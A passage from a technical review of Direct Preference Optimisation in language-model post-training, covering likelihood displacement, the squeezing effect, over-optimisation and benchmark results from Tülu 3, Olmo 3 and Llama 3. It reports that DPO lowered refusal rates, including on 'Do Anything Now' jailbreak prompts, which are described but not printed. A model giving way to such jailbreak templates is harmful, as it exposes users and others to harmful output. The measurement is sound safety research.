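DPO had the opposite effect, lowering the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rate fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO was often lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as it had lowered "Never" in favour of "No", and some of that probability went to answers that complied.

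One remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen answer:

loss = DPO loss − λ log π_θ(y_c | x)

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the added term. In the earlier example, log-ratios of −8 and −16 gave a DPO loss of 0.371. Log-ratios of +4 and −4 give the same DPO loss, because the margin is also 0.8. But with λ at 0.1, the added term is 1.2 lower in the second case, so training now favours making the chosen answer more likely.

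The other remedy is to remove pairs whose answers are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, after adjusting for length. Both remedies prevented the fall in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

Filtering worked here partly because it removed pairs that gave little information about whether to refuse. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, and training on either kind alone also reduced refusals. Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF result is consistent with this, since removing such pairs also made DPO's answers safer. Neither result shows that developers should discard most of an ordinary preference dataset. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following,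 which suggests displacement is usually benign in that setting. The SFT loss is easier to apply because it keeps all the data, and it also helped in the answer-format experiments of *Metis-SPECS*.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way chosen answers can lose probability, which they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an unlikely answer, nearly all the other answers lose probability too, and the answer that was already most likely gains it.

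This follows from how a model turns logits into probabilities. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token reduces its own logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely token therefore gets the largest boost. The table shows one large step (with a step size of 1) for an invented set of four tokens:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
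| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

When D, the least likely token, is pushed down, it loses only 4 percentage points of probability, but A gains 12. The other 8 points come from B and C, which lose about a third of their probability although neither was rejected. If B is part of a good answer, that answer becomes less likely. Pushing down A instead spreads its lost probability among all the other tokens.

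DPO also pushes up the chosen answer, which cancels the effect on other tokens at the point where the two answers first differ, as in the earlier example with "12" and "13". But after that point, the downward push on the rejected answer acts in contexts that don't occur in the chosen answer. The changes spread to similar contexts through shared weights.

The table also suggests why on-policy data helps. A model's own samples are usually fairly likely under that model, so rejecting one is more like pushing down A. Stored answers from another model may be very unlikely, like D. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, similarly finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one that the model already identifies as wrong.

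The weight in DPO's gradient is meant to stop such pushes, but it shrinks slowly when β is low. In the example with log-ratios of −8 and −16, the rejected answer is 9 million times less likely than it was at the start, but the weight has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.31. DPO is therefore still pushing that answer down at more than 60% of the original strength.

Ren and Sutherland use the squeezing effect to explain why chosen answers become less likely when DPO runs for too long. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) tracks the probabilities of several kinds of answer during training, including ungrammatical ones. It also includes outputs from DPO models that degenerate into repetition, as one would expect if probability concentrates on a few tokens.

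Some later papers treat squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same thing, but squeezing doesn't explain every case. In Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments with Llama-3-8B, "Yes" started as the most likely token, with a probability of 0.99, so squeezing should have raised it. Instead, it fell to 0.03. The chosen and rejected tokens also followed the same text, so the two pushes cancelled for other tokens. The similarity between tokens' lists explains the fall better.

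Ren's remedy is to include the rejected answers in the SFT data, so that they are no longer so unlikely when DPO begins. DPO then pushes them down from a higher starting point, which causes less squeezing. He reports that models trained this way won more comparisons than models trained the usual way.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead. It attributes squeezing to downward pushes that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation discourages movement in those directions by calculating each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher.

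### Over-optimisation

A model can also get worse simply because DPO has changed it too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this problem in standard RLHF. They used one reward model in place of people and trained a second one on its labels. As they optimised a policy against the second model, the first model's score rose only up to a certain point.

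DPO can lead to over-optimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. With all three methods, the win rate rose at first as the KL divergence from the reference model increased, then fell.

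Performance often began to decline early. With a low β, which allows the policy to move further from the reference model, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once and reached much higher KL divergences for the same β. IPO, which has a fixed target for the margin, was less prone to over-optimisation and showed almost none with the largest model.

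Rafailov and colleagues fitted the results with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

performance = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of 0.15 for a and 0.05 for b, performance is 0.29 at a KL divergence of 10, peaks at 0.37 when the divergence is about 55, and falls to 0.25 at 200. The formula fitted much better than a quadratic curve in the KL divergence but no better than a quadratic curve in d, so the results show that performance rises and then falls, but not that it follows this particular formula.

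They attribute the decline to a gap in DPO's objective, which doesn't determine the probability of an answer that nobody has judged. Yin and colleagues' zero-loss example illustrates this gap. To see how a network assigns these probabilities, they trained a small one to choose a path through a tree with three options at each of three steps. After SFT on three paths and DPO on one preference pair, much of the probability often went to paths that were in neither dataset. The outcome varied a lot between repeated runs, as expected if the data don't determine the solution.

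In the same experiments, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the fall in the chosen answers' log-probabilities and found the same rise and decline. A moderate fall went with better summaries and a large fall with worse ones. Preventing any such fall could therefore also prevent some of the improvement.

They also measured how well a summary's length explained the variation in implicit rewards. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model and in models held close to the reference model by a high β. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, learns simple features such as length first, and that this could harm its performance on unfamiliar data. If so, raising β would reduce over-optimisation but make the model rely more on length, a cue that may not transfer. Adding a correction for length did not prevent over-optimisation.

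The quarter-pass result is direct evidence that early stopping would have produced better summaries, but it is hard to know when to stop. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was related to the win rate, which fits Chen and colleagues' results. Developers therefore have to generate answers at several points during training and judge them. With 256 test prompts, as in these experiments, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints could easily be due to chance. The test prompts were also Reddit posts like those used in training, so the best stopping point for a new domain may be different.

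## Evidence from published training pipelines

Reports on released models often give benchmark scores after each training stage. These scores show what DPO adds to full-scale models, but the other stages make its own effect hard to isolate. The best evidence on generalisation comes from Tülu 3, whose developers held out some benchmarks while building the model.

### Benchmarks held back from development

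For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards only correct ones. They chose their data and settings using a development set of benchmarks. A second set tested most of the same skills with different tasks, and they did not look at those scores during development.

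Tülu's DPO stage used about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The team made the pairs with an updated version of the UltraFeedback procedure, using GPT-4o to rate the answers. The chosen answer was the highest-rated one, and the rejected answer was a random lower-rated one. In some pairs, one answer came from Tülu's own SFT model. Training used the length-normalised DPO loss.

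The table gives average scores on five development benchmarks and their five held-back counterparts:

| Model | Benchmarks | SFT | DPO | Final (after RLVR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | Development | 64.9 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| 8B | Held back | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| 70B | Development | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 70B | Held back | 41.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

The held-back tasks are harder, so the distance between the two sets means little. What matters is that DPO raised the held-back average for both models, and by more than RLVR did. The gains are much less even when divided by skill:

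| Change from SFT to DPO | 8B, development | 8B, held back | 70B, development | 70B, held back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | +2.8 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Maths | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Programming | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| Following instructions | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

Four of the ten held-out scores fell after DPO. Most of the larger model's held-out gain came from programming, where it solved 16 more problems after DPO on a benchmark of only 148. Its average gain on the other four skills was about 1.5 points.

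Chance may also play a part. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on the 70B model with three random seeds, its development average varied from 70.0 to 72.6. DPO raised the score on the full development set from 72.6 to 76.2, a gain only 1 point larger than that spread. The 8B model varied by only 0.3 points across five seeds, and DPO raised its average by 4.1. These repeats used development benchmarks, so the noise in the held-back scores is unknown.

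### Skills that transferred and skills that did not

In maths, DPO greatly improved scores on the development benchmark, MATH, but barely improved them on the held-back one. Lambert and colleagues conclude that they had partly overfitted to MATH, which often requires answers in the typesetting language LaTeX. Their models also tended to use LaTeX on the held-back problems, which don't call for it. This often interfered with the reasoning and prevented the scoring software from finding the answer. Some of the gains therefore failed to carry over because the models didn't adapt to a new format.

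Instruction following transferred better, at least in the smaller model. The development benchmark, IFEval, checks 25 types of constraint, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The held-out version has 52 new constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. DPO raised the 8B model's score from 72.8 to 81.1 on the old constraints and from 17.6 to 23.9 on the new ones.

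The 70B model hardly changed on either test. Its preference data lacked about 20,000 pairs that the smaller model's data included. For each of these pairs, GPT-4o loosened one constraint in a prompt, and a response to the looser prompt became the rejected answer to the original prompt. The two answers therefore differ in whether they meet the constraint, much as the two answers in each *Metis-SPECS* pair differ in format. The missing pairs may explain the 70B model's small change, but that model also had less room to improve on IFEval after SFT. Even the final models met the new constraints less than 28% of the time, compared with more than 82% for the old ones.

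Safety scores fell during DPO, from 93.1 to 87.2 for the 8B model and from 94.4 to 89.0 for the 70B model. The largest drop was on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which wrap a harmful request in a template designed to get round a model's safeguards. The 8B model refused 88.3% of these after SFT and 69.7% after DPO. Both models improved on a test that includes harmless requests with alarming wording, so they may simply have become less likely to refuse in general. The evaluation had no held-out safety benchmark.

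### More imitation or more contrast

A rise in scores after DPO doesn't show that the DPO loss caused it, because the stage also introduces new prompts and answers from other models. One way to check is to continue SFT on the same chosen answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Olmo 3* with a more recent family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The preference data for Think follows the delta learning recipe, with Qwen3 32B writing every chosen answer and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, for 200,000 prompts. These are the results for a development version of the 7B Think model:

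| Training | Average of ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| SFT | 70.3 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The extra SFT lowered all ten scores, while DPO raised seven of them. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the chosen answers were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from, so it had nothing to gain from imitating them. Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, so its answers were not poor. The result is good evidence that the rejected answers contributed something, though gentler SFT might have lowered the scores less. It also fits the earlier experiments in which DPO had the advantage when the chosen answers were no longer worth imitating.

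The Instruct model's data combined pairs of this kind with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The first judged pairs produced a worse model than an older dataset did. Ettinger and colleagues suspected that the answers within each pair differed little because most of the models writing them were too good. They made sure that weaker models answered every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one, and they found these changes critical.

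### Scores after each stage of Olmo 3

The table shows how the two 7B models progressed. AIME is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench contains instruction constraints that the team treats as unseen:

| Benchmark | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: final | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
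| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in chat, as it did in Tülu 3, where the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.4 to 33.5. It also improved performance on competition maths, even though none of the preference pairs were labelled for correctness.

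On IFBench, which tests unseen constraints, DPO lowered the Think model's score at both sizes but raised the Instruct model's at both sizes, from 29.7 to 36.3 at 32B. RLVR raised all four scores. Its larger gains on IFEval and IFBench are unsurprising, because RLVR included training on meeting constraints. Extending RLVR from 750 to 2,300 steps raised the 32B Think model's IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1, though its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by five points.

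### Starting reinforcement learning from a DPO model

If reinforcement learning comes last anyway, the DPO stage may be unnecessary. Ettinger and colleagues tested this by running RLVR for 1,000 steps from the 7B Think model's SFT version and from its DPO version:

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

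Starting from DPO gave a final average 2.2 points higher across ten benchmarks. It was ahead on eight and behind by half a point or less on the other two. The scores come from a single run, and the largest difference, 7.5 points, was on a set of science questions that was the noisiest benchmark in the team's measurements. Without that benchmark, the average lead is 1.6 points.

One possible reason is that the DPO model could solve more problems at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning can make occasional successes more reliable. With up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the DPO model was more likely than the SFT model to solve it at least once, even though its token choices were less varied.

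Lambert and colleagues ran a similar test on school maths problems while developing Tülu 3. Reinforcement learning reached the same reward on the training problems whether it started from the SFT model or the DPO model, but the SFT model had to move further from its original distribution to get there. Stronger starting models usually did better on the test problems.

Both results agree with the *Metis-SPECS* experiment, in which a DPO cold start led to better scores after GRPO. But in the Olmo comparison, DPO was an additional training stage that used answers from a much stronger model. The comparison shows that the stage was worth adding, but not that DPO was the best use of the extra data and computation.

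### Why developers chose DPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tried both PPO and DPO and chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. Meta trained in several rounds and mainly used the newest preference data, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. It added an SFT loss on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.2, to stop their log-probability from falling. It also excluded special formatting tokens from the DPO loss to make training more stable.

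In a direct comparison by Lambert and colleagues, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about four hours on one, a fourteenfold difference in machine time. PPO's average score was slightly lower, but the team had not tuned the reward model and thought more effort could well improve PPO's result.

DPO also needed tuning. The team trained an early SFT model, which averaged 55.7, on UltraFeedback with several methods. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2 and the better of two PPO runs 55.5. Six versions of length-normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 57.3, and only two beat the SFT model. With the same β and learning rate, one pass through the data gave 57.3 and three passes gave 53.4. The published model reflects the best of these settings, so another team's first attempt at DPO may well achieve less.

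Training time also excludes the compute used to make the data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of Olmo 3's energy use, reports about 4.9 million GPU hours for generating synthetic data. That total covers the data for SFT and DPO and the filtering of prompts for RLVR.

A developer who adopts DPO for these reasons has learned that it gives good results for the money. That isn't evidence that DPO generalises better than PPO, because PPO might generalise better and still cost too much to use.

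### Recipes chosen by benchmark

Developers keep the recipes that score well, so published scores tend to flatter every stage. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and used their evaluation suite to select the best candidates. Lambert and colleagues chose their preference data to maximise the development average. The same selection affects comparisons between finished models:

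| Model | Development average | Held-back average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 65.1 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.9 | 36.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 76.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 74.1 | 51.3 |

These averages cover more benchmarks than the earlier ones. Tülu 3 leads Llama on the benchmarks that guided Tülu 3's development but trails on the held-back ones. Meta may have used some of the held-back benchmarks when developing Llama, which would exaggerate Tülu 3's deficit on them. Either way, a two-point lead on development benchmarks is weak evidence that a model will be better on new tasks.

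Training data can also contain the test questions. Lambert and colleagues found that several public datasets overlapped with their benchmarks, and removed 3.5% of one programming dataset for this reason. Both teams searched for shared sequences of words, which can miss reworded questions. Tülu 3 also starts from Meta's base models, whose pretraining data the team could not inspect. Overlap in pretraining would affect scores both before and after DPO, so it would distort absolute scores more than the change between stages.

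Few reports describe what failed, which makes successful recipes look more dependable than they are. *Tülu 3* does describe an unsuccessful trial of online DPO on maths problems. The method brought little or no improvement on school maths and made performance on MATH worse, so the team dropped it after limited testing.

### How common DPO is in 2026

DPO remains a standard part of openly documented recipes, usually alongside reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical components of modern post-training. The order varies:

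| Model | Stages after pretraining |
| --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Limite 1B | Distillation, DPO, two rounds of reinforcement learning, SFT, more reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | SFT, online DPO |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | SFT, GRPO, online DPO |
| Mellum 2 | SFT, RLVR |

The details for Limite come from its developers' report, *Limite 1B* (2026). The details for Apertus come from *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes what models do with the information they represent.

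Mistral AI's models use DPO to improve conversation after other training has taught them to reason. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the current policy writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model estimates the probability p that the first is better. Instead of declaring one answer the winner, the loss weights both possibilities. Leaving out Mistral's adjustments for stability, it is

loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

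where m is the first answer's implicit reward minus the second's. If p is 0.7, the loss is lowest when m is 0.85, so the margin has a finite target, as it does in IPO. An answer that gets stuck in a loop automatically loses. Mistral found that this online version matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or offline DPO. The contrast with Tülu 3's failed attempt may come down to the goal, since Mistral was training for general preferences and the Tülu team for correct maths.

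Developers can do without preference pairs when a program can check the model's answers. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this was true for every prompt in Mellum 2's reinforcement learning data, so the team used those checks as the reward and did not need a separate reward model.

Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, lists several other uses of DPO from 2025. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 applied it to reasoning traces, Liquid AI's LFM2 used a length-normalised version before RLVR, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combined it with a related loss. Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can achieve better results. DPO seems to work especially well in recipes like Olmo's, which use answers from many teacher models, and may do less in simpler ones. These are hypotheses from an experienced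 developer rather than results from a controlled test.

No one can calculate what share of all new models are trained with DPO, because the developers of the leading closed models don't publish their full training recipes. Outsiders can't tell from released weights alone whether a model was trained with DPO either. *Represented but misread* tracked the Olmo and Apertus models between training stages because their developers had released the intermediate versions, but for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 it compared only the pretrained and final models.
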